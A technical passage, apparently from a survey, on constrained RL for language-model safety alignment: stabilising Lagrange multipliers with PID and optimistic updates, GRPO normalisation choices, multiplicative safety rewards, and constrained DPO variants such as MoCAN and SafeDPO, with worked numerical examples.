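where the variance is across the responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. An error in λ is therefore multiplied by 1 − ηVar(cost)/β at each update, and it shrinks only if η is below 2β/Var(cost). With flags as costs and 10% of responses flagged, the variance is at most 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which gives a limit of 2.2 for β = 0.1. The step of 5 in the opening example was more than twice that. With a step of 1, the same run overshoots once and is within half a percentage point of its target after seven updates.

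Halving β halves the largest safe step size. Early in training, when the policy might be harmful half the time, the variance of the harm flags could be 0.25 and the limit on the step size 0.8. Severity scores can vary much more than flags. If scores for the same prompt had a standard deviation of 7.5, the limit would be about 0.004, so a step size that works for flags can be hundreds of times too large for scores.

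### Proportional and derivative control

Engineers have long dealt with late corrections in thermostats, engines and other machines. In their terms, the ordinary update of λ is integral control, because λ is a running sum of past errors. Stooke and colleagues added the other two parts of a standard PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂)

Δ is the current cost minus d. I is the running sum of Δ, kept at zero or above. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last measurement, or zero if the cost fell. The three gains K weight these terms, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update.

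Suppose K_I = 1, K_P = 2, K_D = 0 and d = 0.10, and the cost drops from 0.30 to 0.20 while the running sum goes from 2.0 to 2.1. An ordinary multiplier would rise from 2.0 to 2.1, because the cost is still over the limit. With the proportional term, the multiplier falls from 2.4 to 2.3, so the penalty starts to ease as the cost falls, before it overshoots the limit.

In the game above, a proportional gain of K has the same effect near the solution as raising μ by K. But a stronger KL penalty also changes which policy is best, whereas the proportional term does not, because it is zero once the cost equals the limit. Stooke and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the proportional term can only add damping.

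They tested the controller with PPO on simulated robots, from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. Raising K_I alone also got rid of the oscillations, but λ jumped between extremes from one update to the next, and the robots earned less reward. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation at moderate values of K_I while keeping the reward high. The proportional term also reduced the total violation during training over a wide range of K_I in all four tasks where they compared the settings. The derivative term prevented overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

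The gains still depend on the units of the two signals. If every quality score is multiplied by 10, the right λ is ten times larger and the gains must grow in proportion. Stooke and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the cost's gradient to the size of the reward's, after which runs with rewards 100 times apart in scale learned in nearly the same way. (GRPO's normalisation also alters the balance between the two signals.)

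Momentum, a standard way to speed up training, works in the opposite direction. It adds a fraction of the previous update to the current one, which Sohrabi and colleagues proved amounts to a smoothed proportional term with a negative gain. At the common momentum setting of 0.9, this gain is nine times the size of the integral gain, so λ rises faster when the cost is improving and more slowly when it is getting worse. At 0.1, it is only about a ninth of the size.

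The experiments used classifiers. In one, an image classifier had to switch off 70% of the channels in each layer. With ordinary multiplier updates, every layer switched off 5 to 28 percentage points more than required, and test accuracy was 84.1%. With proportional control, every layer ended within 2 points of its target, and accuracy was 86.2%. Setting the proportional gain too high made the network switch off too few channels, so the gain needs some tuning.

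The main weakness of proportional control is its sensitivity to noise. In a batch of 128 responses with a true flagged rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. An error of that size changes λ by about 0.013 under the ordinary update with a step size of 0.5, but a proportional gain of 10 changes it by 0.27. In a task that required a classifier to treat demographic groups alike, Sohrabi and colleagues found that an unsmoothed proportional term made λ unstable. With heavy smoothing, training accuracy reached 92.4%, compared with 89% without smoothing.

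But smoothing brings back some of the delay. A moving average that keeps 90% of its old value at each step lags the true cost by nine steps. If the ordinary update of λ used that average in the bilinear game with σ = 1, the step size would have to be smaller than about μ/9, even with λ updated first. Sohrabi and colleagues smoothed only the proportional term, which keeps the running sum up to date. A larger batch reduces the noise without adding delay, but it takes ten times as many responses to cut the standard error from 2.7 points to 0.8.

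A blunter way to prevent overshoot is to reset λ to zero as soon as the cost drops below the limit. This worked almost as well as proportional control on the image network, where the constraint could be measured exactly. On a language model, a single batch whose measured cost happened to fall below the limit would remove the whole penalty.

### Optimistic updates

Another remedy is to update with a guess at the next gradient instead of the current one. If g_t is the gradient at step t, the optimistic update uses

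2g_t − g_{t−1}

which is the current gradient plus its most recent change. On a circular path, the ordinary gradient points along the circle and never towards its centre. The added change bends the path inwards.

*ReLOAD* (Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Ascent-Descent) uses optimistic updates for both the policy and the multiplier. The paper proves that the last iterate then converges, provided that training can optimise directly over how often the agent takes each action in each state, and that making only one of the two updates optimistic isn't enough in general. In the bilinear game with α = 0.1 and σ = 1, the distance from the equilibrium after 1,000 steps grows to 145 times its original size with ordinary updates, grows by 5% if only λ's update is optimistic, and shrinks to 0.6% of its original size if both are.

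Changing the policy's update takes more work than changing the update of λ, which takes a line of code. Successive batches contain different responses, so a gradient computed on the previous batch is a poor guide to what the same gradient would be on the current batch. ReLOAD keeps a copy of the previous value network, which predicts future rewards, and evaluates both the previous and current networks on the same batch.

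The proof that making only one of the two updates optimistic is not enough relies on a single counterexample, a bilinear game, which has no curvature. A KL penalty adds curvature on the policy's side, so the counterexample does not cover that case. Sohrabi and colleagues showed that making only the multiplier's update optimistic is the same as proportional–integral control with equal gains. A larger proportional gain damps even the bilinear game, without changing how the policy learns.

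Moskovitz and colleagues tested ReLOAD on five robot-control tasks, chosen because ordinary training oscillated on them. With two learning algorithms, ReLOAD finished with a better combination of reward and constraint violation than ordinary updates, PID control, or a multiplier fixed at the average learned in earlier runs. The walker that had alternated between walking and lying down learned to walk on its knees, so it kept moving while staying under the height limit.

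They also found that an existing benchmark for constrained control had used extreme thresholds, chosen to avoid oscillation. At an extreme threshold, one of the two signals dominates, so training swings little between them. Good results on such a benchmark are therefore little evidence of stability at intermediate thresholds.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that an optimistic method converges geometrically, meaning the error shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per step. That fraction depends on the problem and may be tiny. Li and colleagues proved a similar theorem for language models with a KL penalty. The last policy and the last λ approach the solution geometrically if training can choose any distribution over responses, but if the policy is a neural network, they approach only a neighbourhood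 of the solution, whose size depends on the error in each policy update.

### Regularisation and dual descent

Ding and colleagues also analysed a method that damps both sides by changing the problem slightly. It rewards the policy for staying random and penalises large multipliers, so that λ leaks a little at each step:

λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(cost − d))

The leak makes old violations count for less, which damps the swings. It also lets the cost settle slightly above the limit d, because λ stops changing only when the cost exceeds d by τλ. With τ = 0.01 and λ near 1.2, the share of flagged responses would settle at about 11.2% under a 10% limit. Resilient constrained learning loosens the limit by the same amount, u = λ/w, when w = 1/τ. Ding and colleagues suggest tightening the limit in advance so that the last iterate meets the original limit.

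Dual descent optimises the policy almost fully before each update of λ. It depends on a bonus for randomness, which, like a KL penalty, gives every λ a single best policy. The updates to λ are then ordinary descent on a smooth, convex curve, so λ does not oscillate if the steps are small enough. The drawback is that every update requires an inner training run.

Lu and colleagues proved that one policy update per step is enough if λ also leaks and the first policy is trained accurately. Their method needs on the order of 1/ε^3.5 policy updates, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the last iterate within ε of the best reward and of the limits. Halving the error therefore takes about 11 times as many updates. With K policy updates per step, the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K, so with three updates per step, halving the error takes about five times as many. Several earlier guarantees had an exponent of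 6, which means 64 times as many. These are worst-case rates for problems small enough to list every state and action, or for policies with a simple log-linear form. In an example with two actions, the method's reward gap and constraint violation both went to zero, while an ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating.

The most useful part of their algorithm for a language model may be its last step. After finding λ, it goes back to the initial policy and trains again with λ held fixed, so the objective doesn't change while the deployed policy trains. One version fixes λ at its average over the whole first run. Because λ is a single number, this avoids the problems of averaging networks, but the average can be biased when the swings are large. Over updates 9 to 16 of the opening example, it is 1.60 instead of 1.22, and a policy trained at that weight would give the full answer only 0.3%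 of the time. The error is on the safe side here, but smaller steps towards the end of the first run would reduce it.

### What developers have tried on language models

Most of this evidence comes from robots, classifiers and proofs. Language-model runs have mainly relied on simpler methods. Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model, updated λ with a moving average of the cost model's scores. It also used division by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues had done earlier to keep a large λ from causing destructively large policy changes.

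In Safe RLHF's update of ln λ, the effective step size for λ grows with the square of λ. This makes the update slow when λ is small and could make it unstable when λ is large. With α = 0.04, the step is 0.04 when λ is 1 but 4 when λ is 10. Safe RLHF used all these measures together, so its results can't show how much each one contributed to stability.

Moskovitz and colleagues used bounded multipliers in their experiments with GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion parameters. They passed each raw multiplier through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a weight w between 0 and 1. When there is one constraint, it gets weight w and the main objective gets 1 − w. The ratio of the constraint's weight to the main objective's can still grow as large as necessary, but neither weight can make the update excessively large. With two constraints, the main objective gets 2 − w₁ − w₂, so when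 one constraint is inactive, the other's weight can never exceed the main objective's. A limit that needed a multiplier of 1.22 would then be impossible to enforce.

A bounded weight can also get stuck near its limit. The GPT-2 experiments used the tanh function for constraints that had to hold exactly, which keeps weights between −1 and 1. A raw value of 3 gives a weight of 0.995, and the raw value has to fall to 0.55 to halve that weight. The curve is also nearly flat at 3, so each update is only about 1% of its size at zero. The runs did better with momentum of 0.1 or none, because higher momentum kept the weights high for too long after the policy had met its targets. This fits Sohrabi and colleagues' analysis of momentum.

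They also updated the multipliers using the rewards each response actually earned, because early in training the network that predicts future rewards was often wrong about whether the policy was meeting its targets.

Despite these measures, All-PPO, the variant that caps both rewards, still oscillated widely. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to intermediate thresholds, which had also caused trouble for the robots.

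When Dai and colleagues repeated the ξ-PPO variant on Alpaca-7B, they found that tanh kept the multiplier high for too long after the constraint was met. They replaced it with a cut-off at −1 and 1. Inside those bounds, the cut-off does not slow the multiplier, which starts to fall as soon as the error changes sign.

Li and colleagues tested optimistic updates more directly by training Alpaca-7B with PPO on about 27,000 prompts, using the quality and cost models released with Safe RLHF. They chose large step sizes, including 0.5 for ln λ, to make ordinary primal-dual training unstable. With the optimistic update, the final policy met the safety limit and kept a competitive quality score, while the ordinary update ended with worse safety. On test prompts, the optimistic version scored better on both safety and quality.

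Their theorem requires optimistic updates for both the policy and λ, but this experiment used them only for ln λ and trained the policy with ordinary PPO. Sohrabi and colleagues' equivalence makes the run in effect a test of proportional–integral control on a 7-billion-parameter language model. Its success suggests that changing only the multiplier's update can be enough when there is a KL penalty. The run does not show that optimistic updates help at ordinary step sizes, where the simpler fix of a smaller step might have worked just as well. The same cost model guided training and scored the final policies, so the experiment shows only that safety improved by that model's measure.

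## Combining quality and penalty in each update

The multiplier λ can reduce harm only by changing how the policy updates. In the simplest update its effect is linear. Stooke and colleagues write one step, with step size α, as

new parameters = old parameters + α∇E[R] − λα∇E[C]

where ∇ is the direction that raises an average fastest. Doubling λ doubles the push against cost and leaves the push towards quality unchanged. But most training methods rescale the signals before the update, and the same λ can then do much more or much less.

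### Weights that sum to one

Safe RLHF divides the combined signal by 1 + λ, which gives quality a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 4, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Cost still has four times the weight of quality, so the division shortens the update without changing its direction. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to multimodal models, uses the same division.

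Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty evenly between the two signals, so its strength stays at β/2 whatever λ is, even as the signals shrink. This limits how far raising λ can move the policy. As λ grows, the best policy approaches π_ref · e^(−2C/β), rescaled to sum to 1. With their β of 0.1, a response that costs 1 point more than a refusal can become about 500 million times less likely relative to that refusal than under π_ref, so the limit hardly matters. If the cost scores were ten times smaller, the factor would be only about 7.

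Girgis and colleagues use a softmax function to make the weights sum to one, as Roy and colleagues had done earlier to keep multipliers bounded. Each signal has an adjustable number z, and its weight is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all the signals. With one constraint, this matches Safe RLHF's weights if λ is e^z for the cost divided by e^z for quality. With more constraints, raising one weight lowers all the others. If quality and two constraints each have a weight of 1/3, adding 1.39 to one constraint's z changes the weights to 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. A constraint that the policy can't meet therefore ends up with nearly all the weight, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that progress on everything else may then stall.

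### Two ways to standardise

GRPO's standardised score for a response is its advantage, A, and the standard deviation it divides by is the group's spread. With two signals there are two ways to compute the advantage. Add-first GRPO combines the signals and then standardises the total:

S = w_R · R − w_C · C

A = (S − mean of S) / spread of S

Standardise-first GRPO standardises each signal and then combines them:

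A = w_R · (R − mean of R) / spread of R − w_C · (C − mean of C) / spread of C

Suppose both weights are 1, the signals are uncorrelated, and quality has a standard deviation of 1.0. Cost has a standard deviation of 0.3, as it would if the detector flagged 10% of the group. The total then has a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 0.3²) = 1.04. Under add-first GRPO, being one standard deviation better in quality raises a response's advantage by 0.96, while being one standard deviation worse in cost lowers it by only 0.29. Quality therefore has more than three times the influence of cost, even though the weights are equal.

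Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved the general version of this result in *MO-GRPO* and found an extreme case. They trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under add-first GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model stopped writing Japanese and answered in simple English, which the readability measure scored at 0.99. GPT-4o-mini preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time. Under standardise-first GRPO, called MO-GRPO in the paper, it preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time.

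In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also standardise each reward before adding them, then rescale the combined advantages over the whole batch. They point out that GRPO discards information by adding the rewards first. In a group of two responses, it assigns advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO doubles the advantages in the second case, where one response satisfied both criteria and the other satisfied neither. On a tool-calling task, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7% and its accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%, averaged over five runs.

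Neither method had a limit to enforce. Safety flags also cause a separate problem because they are rare. The table shows standardised costs in a group of 16. The last column shows how many more quality points a harmful answer would need to break even with a safe one, if both weights are 1 and quality has a spread of 1.

| Flagged responses | Cost score if flagged | Cost score if not flagged | Quality needed to offset a flag |
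|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 3.9 | −0.26 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1.7 | −0.58 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0 | – | – |

The cost score is highest when only one answer in a group is flagged, and that flag may be a false positive. With a false positive rate of 2%, about 24% of groups on a harmless prompt would contain exactly one flag, and a good answer would then get a cost score of 3.9. Dividing by a small spread also magnifies the noise in the update, a general concern raised in *RAGEN-2* (2026).

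A group with no flagged responses provides no safety signal under either method. If the detector flags 1% of responses, spread evenly over prompts, 85% of groups will have no flagged responses.

### When only one signal varies

If only one signal varies within a group, add-first GRPO cancels that signal's weight. For example, when no answer in the group is flagged, the total is w_R · R plus a constant. The spread of the total is then w_R times the spread of quality, so dividing by it removes w_R. Quality gets full weight even if λ has grown so large that w_R is close to zero.

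The next table compares a group containing one flag with a group containing none, using weights of 0.05 on quality and 0.95 on cost, which correspond to λ = 19. It gives the weight on each signal in standard deviations. Quality has a spread of 1 and is uncorrelated with cost.

| Method | Quality, one flag among 16 | Cost, one flag among 16 | Quality, no flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
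| Add first | 0.21 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Standardise first | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Subtracting only the mean preserves the original Lagrangian. The penalty signal in the flagged group is then 4.6 times as strong as the quality signal in the unflagged group. Add-first GRPO makes the two signals about equally strong, and raising λ further can't change their ratio much. Standardise-first GRPO makes the penalty signal 19 times as strong as the quality signal.

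The same cancellation can make a tiny penalty act like a large one if all the responses in a group are equally good and differ only in their penalties. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a severe case involving a bonus instead of a penalty. Language-model agents trained on simulated household tasks and received a small bonus for correctly predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus was the main thing that varied, so its coefficient cancelled. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced advantages of about the same size, and all three agents learned to predict well but completed at most 1% of tasks. Removing only the division by the spread brought the success rate back to that of an agent with no bonus.

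When Liu and colleagues removed the division, however, their tool-calling model learned to call tools correctly, but 0% of its answers were correctly formatted. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness probably dominated once the division no longer scaled up format differences in groups with equal correctness. The division amplifies whichever signal varies, which helped Liu's model with the format but ruined Wang's agents.

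### Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues combined standardise-first GRPO with learned softmax weights and called the result Constrained GRPO. Their argument against adding first begins with a single group. Let N_R be the average, over the group's responses, of each response's quality minus the mean, times the gradient of its log-probability. Define N_C in the same way for cost. The add-first update is D/σ, where D = w_R · N_R − w_C · N_C and σ is the spread of the total. Their theorem builds on the rate at which this update changes as the cost weight rises:

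−N_C/σ + D · Cov(S, C)/σ³

The first term is the intended effect, a stronger push against cost. The second arises because σ also depends on the weight. They argue that this dependence changes the influence of quality and of every other constraint, and so alters both the size and direction of the update.

The claim about direction is wrong for a single group. The second term is a multiple of D, the direction the update already has, so it changes only the step's length, and add-first GRPO always points the same way as the original Lagrangian. The direction becomes wrong when a batch sums groups with different spreads, as in the table above. Every real batch does this, so the paper's conclusion still holds, but for a different reason.

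Standardise-first GRPO changes the update's direction even within one group, because it divides N_R and N_C by different numbers. Girgis and colleagues partly concede this, saying that their method does not exactly preserve the original objective but gives a more stable learning signal. The limit is unaffected, since λ still responds to the raw flag rate, but the policy gives up quality on different prompts to meet it. If quality scores are equally spread on two prompts, a flag counts about twice as much on a prompt where flags are rare as on one where the detector flags half the responses.

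The first experiment used the grid with lava and a battery, and rewarded the agent only for reaching the goal. Over five seeds, standardise-first training was more stable, and the violation rates rose to their 1% limits as the agent used the risk it was allowed. Add-first training kept both rates near zero from early on, although the learned multipliers were small. With fixed weights, the add-first agent avoided lava almost completely at a lava weight of only 0.01. Cancellation would explain this, because the goal reward is identical across a group whenever all eight attempts succeed or all fail.

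The second experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan driving routes on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recorded traffic. The model had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each 99% of the time, while maximising an average of progress, comfort and similar measures. The overall score is that average multiplied by the scores from the safety checks, so one violation makes a scene's score zero. The first three columns of results cover real scenes. The synthetic scenes start from a disturbed position that the car has to correct.

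| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| PPO on the overall score | 0.944 | 0.731 | 0.862 | 0.589 | 0.415 |
| Learned weights, add first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
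| Learned weights, standardise first | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Standardising before adding worked better than adding before standardising on both sets of scenes. In the add-first run, the weight on the drivable area rose almost to 1 and the weight on the main objective fell almost to 0, yet compliance stayed below 99% and progress kept improving for much of the run. Cancellation can also explain this failure, which is the opposite of the one in the gridworld. In scenes where all 16 planned routes comply, or all 16 break the same rule, progress gets full weight however small its assigned weight is.

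PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with learned multipliers, had the best overall score on the synthetic scenes and the fewest collisions on both sets, but made slower progress. The main advantage of Constrained GRPO here is that it doesn't need the second 3-billion-parameter model that PPO-Lagrangian uses as its value network. No method kept the car on the drivable area in at least 99% of test scenes.

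In the last experiment, the Qwen2.5 models had to solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset in as few words as possible. Constraints required 99% of answers to have the right format and 99% to be whole numbers. The required accuracy was 75%, 90% or 95%, depending on the model's size.

| Method | Correct, 1.5B model | Correct, 3B model | Correct, 7B model | Tokens per answer, 7B model |
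|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 127 |
| Learned weights, add first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 120 |
| Learned weights, standardise first | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% | 257 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% | 328 |

Standardising first gave the most accurate small models. At 7 billion parameters, it was about as accurate as PPO-Lagrangian and gave shorter answers. The comparison with GDPO is less informative, because GDPO has no accuracy limit and could give up accuracy for shorter answers. Girgis and colleagues report that the models met their limits on the training problems, but none met the accuracy limit on the test problems. The largest add-first model missed it by 22 points.

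*SafeDojo* (2026) has since adopted separate standardisation with a learned multiplier for robot control. *SafeCRS* (2026) also standardises its signals separately, but uses fixed weights to recommend products while respecting users' safety needs.

### Other ways to set the scale

Most of the trouble comes from dividing by a spread that differs from group to group. *TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, subtracts the group's mean but divides by the spread of the whole batch, so that one rare success can't dominate an update. Developers could do the same for quality and cost separately. Every group in a batch would then use the same two divisors, so a flag would offset the same amount of quality on every prompt, and λ could compensate for the difference in scale between quality and cost. Girgis and colleagues did not test this variant.

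A minimum value for the divisor also helps when flags are very rare. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) used one to train a controller for a hybrid car, which had to finish a trip with its battery near a target charge. After standardising, the method also subtracts a penalty for missing the target, so the division can't rescale this penalty. Since the method doesn't subtract the group's mean from the penalty, it still discourages failure when every attempt in the group fails. The controller met the target 75.4% of the time on average, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian. It also differed in several other ways, including an ordinary Lagrangian penalty that proved necessary in tests.

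*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) supports not subtracting the group mean. With groups of four and rewards of 0 or 1, 69% of the logged groups in one run gave no gradient. Replacing the advantage with +1 for success and −1 for failure, regardless of the rest of the group, raised accuracy by 45.4 percentage points. With groups of eight, the gain shrank to about 4 points, so larger groups solve much of the problem. For safety, an uncentred penalty would mainly help on prompts where the policy is almost always harmful.

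### Multiplying quality by safety

Liu and colleagues found that lowering a reward's weight sometimes has little effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in under 4,000 tokens, and halving the weight on length barely changed how often its answers exceeded that limit. Brevity was much easier to learn than correctness, so the model learned it first. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With this change, GDPO's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers that were too long also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

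The equivalent for safety is to reward quality only if the response is safe. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a graded version that OpenAI used to train GPT-5:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. For safety, a severe violation of the content policy scores 0, a borderline violation scores in between, and a compliant response scores 1.

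This reward is h(1 − C) = h − hC, where h is helpfulness and the flag C is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer therefore loses its entire helpfulness score and earns 0, the same as a useless answer. A refusal scores higher than a harmful answer only if its own helpfulness is above 0, so the helpfulness score also credits indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal or a safe alternative.

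OpenAI compared this approach with its earlier refusal training in two models that otherwise had the same design, data and amount of safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the old one, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Clearly unsafe responses fell by a third. But the new model had also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning began, and OpenAI didn't compare multiplication with a weighted sum or a constraint, so these results favour safe completions over refusals without showing how much the multiplication contributed.

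The driving experiment did make that comparison, and the product did badly. GRPO and PPO trained directly on the overall score, which is a product, and both ended with a lower overall score than the model they started from. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to a loss of signal. A route that breaks any rule scores zero however good it is otherwise, so a group of such routes gives GRPO no signal to learn from. OpenAI's version is less exposed to this problem because its safety score is graded and a language model can nearly always respond safely by refusing.

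Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores also sets no limit on the violation rate. Suppose a borderline answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, while a helpful refusal scores 0.4 and 1. The borderline answer gets the higher reward, 0.45 against 0.40, so the policy will learn to give it on every such prompt, however many there are. Squaring the safety score would reduce the borderline answer's reward to 0.225 and leave the refusal's at 0.40. But the exponent is then a hand-picked weight, because the logarithm of the reward is log(helpfulness) + 2 · log(safety), and nothing adjusts that weight when the violation rate is too high.

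## Methods that do not train policy and multiplier together

Training the policy and the multiplier λ together is hard to stabilise and takes a lot of memory. Safe RLHF needs a quality model, a cost model and a policy, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) reports that Safe RLHF doesn't fit on a single 96-gigabyte GPU at 7 billion parameters. Developers who don't have enough memory, or whose runs keep oscillating, can choose a fixed λ before training, update it only between rounds of training, or do without it.

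Several of these alternatives replace PPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of response pairs. DPO turns the formula for the best policy around. If π is the best policy for a quality score R, then

R(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so the gap between their log ratios, times β, equals the gap in quality. DPO adjusts the policy until its log ratios predict the annotators' choices, by minimising

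−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

where y_w is the response they preferred and y_l is the other one.

### Solving for the multiplier first

Huang and colleagues find λ before training anything. In the version they call MoCAN, they drew 128 responses from the reference policy for each of 1,000 prompts and scored every response for quality and cost. For any λ, they weight each response in proportion to e^((R − λC)/β), normalizing the weights within each prompt, to estimate how often the best policy would produce it. The weighted average cost falls as λ rises, so a simple search finds the λ at which it equals the limit d. In the earlier example with three equally likely responses, this search would find the correct λ of about 2.88. Trying another limit takes almost no computation, because the scores are already stored.

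The policy is then trained once. MoCAN randomly picks a winner from each pair of responses, with probabilities set by the difference in their R − λC values, and runs DPO on the resulting preference pairs.

A second version, PeCAN, is for developers who have preference data but no quality or cost model. It first trains one model with DPO on helpfulness preferences and another on safety preferences, and uses their log ratios as scores. Because Z(x) is unknown, the scores for each prompt are shifted by a different unknown amount and can't be compared with an absolute threshold. PeCAN instead requires a stated improvement over the reference policy, which cancels the shift. It takes three DPO runs. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the final model achieved the required improvement, because they had no cost model to measure it with.

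Both versions can learn only from responses that the reference policy gave. Suppose that on every dangerous prompt it gives the full answer 99% of the time and refuses 1% of the time. The full answer has quality 1 and cost 1, a refusal scores 0 on both, and β and the cost limit d are both 0.1. The correct λ is 1.68, at which the best policy refuses 90% of the time. But with 128 samples per prompt, 28% of prompts would have no refusal among their samples, and the estimated cost on those prompts would be 1 for any λ. At the correct λ, the estimated average cost would be about 0.34 instead of 0.1. No λ could bring the estimate below 0.28, so the limit would wrongly appear infeasible.

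Chittepu and colleagues estimate λ in the same way for their method LARA, and prove a bound on the error. With K responses per prompt, part of the bound is proportional to

e^(4(R_max + Λ · C_max)/β) / √K

where R_max and C_max are the largest possible sizes of the two scores and Λ is the largest λ considered. Halving β squares the exponential. The bound covers the worst case and is far too pessimistic for choosing K, but it reflects the problem in the example: the further the best policy moves from the reference policy, the more the estimate depends on a few rare responses.

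The quality and cost scores may also be less accurate on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the quality and cost models cause only small errors in the final policy, but they measure the models' errors on the reference policy's responses. If the cost model misses a kind of harm that appears in 1 of every 1,000 of those responses, its measured average error is tiny, even though a trained policy could produce that kind of harm in half of its responses.

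### Updating the multiplier between rounds of training

Even a perfect estimate guarantees the right λ only for the ideal policy, and a trained network may behave differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, correct for this by measuring the trained model. They start from the one-shot method's λ. In each iteration, they sample 64 responses to each of 600 prompts from the current model, score them with the cost model, raise or lower λ according to the result, and train the policy for another epoch of DPO.

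*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) proposed an earlier constrained form of DPO that also alternated between the two updates. Huang and colleagues criticised this method for letting λ go negative.

Zhang and colleagues compared their iterative method with the one-shot method at seven required safety improvements, from 3 to 9 points on the cost model's scale. The one-shot models tended to fall short of the small targets and overshoot the large ones, while the iterative models stayed closer to all seven. The iterative models also had better quality scores at the same level of safety. Both methods trained for the same number of epochs, so the iterative method's extra computation was mainly for generating and scoring responses.

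This result is less favourable to the one-shot method than Huang and colleagues' own test, in which predicted and measured improvements nearly matched. Both groups used the same starting model, preference data and scoring models, so the difference probably comes from training details.

The evidence that iterating helps comes from experiments, and the theory doesn't explain why it does. Zhang and colleagues prove that both methods come close to the best policy within the limit, with an error proportional to the square root of how badly the network approximates arbitrary policies. If the two methods arrive at similar values of λ, the one-shot method has the tighter guarantee. The proof for the iterative method also assumes that each round finds the best policy for the current λ, which one epoch of DPO may not do.

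In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues required a 7-billion-parameter model to become both more harmless and funnier. The model roughly met 14 combinations of targets. Its helpfulness rose by 1.11 points when both targets were 0.2, but fell by 0.02 when both were 1.0.

### Training on labelled pairs

SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues, needs neither scoring models nor new responses. Its data consists of pairs in which annotators have marked the more helpful response and labelled each response safe or unsafe. Before training, SafeDPO edits the pairs:

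- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap places.
- If both are unsafe, SafeDPO discards the pair.

It then runs DPO once. The method needs no threshold because its target is the policy that never gives a harmful response. However, discarding pairs means that the prompts that most need correcting contribute the least training data. If the model that generated the pairs answers a prompt harmfully 90% of the time, about 81% of the pairs for that prompt will have two unsafe responses and be discarded.

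SafeDPO also has an optional margin, Δ, which it subtracts from the gap in log ratios when one response is safe and the other isn't. *BSO* (2026), which proposes a competing method, correctly criticises the margin as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective. Kim and colleagues are also correct in proving that the margin leaves the best policy unchanged. That policy gives the unsafe response in such a pair no probability, so the gap is infinite and subtracting a finite margin doesn't change it. Real training stops at finite gaps, where the margin has a large effect. For example, when β times the gap is 2, a margin of 5 makes the next update about eight times as strong. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, SafeDPO was already very safe with no margin, and a margin of 50 made its answers less helpful.

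Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way. The cost model classified about 97% of the trained model's responses as safe, and GPT-4 classified all of them as safe. Five human annotators then labelled two responses to each of 100 questions.

| Model | Safe, by human label | Helpful, by human label |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 43.0% | 86.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% |
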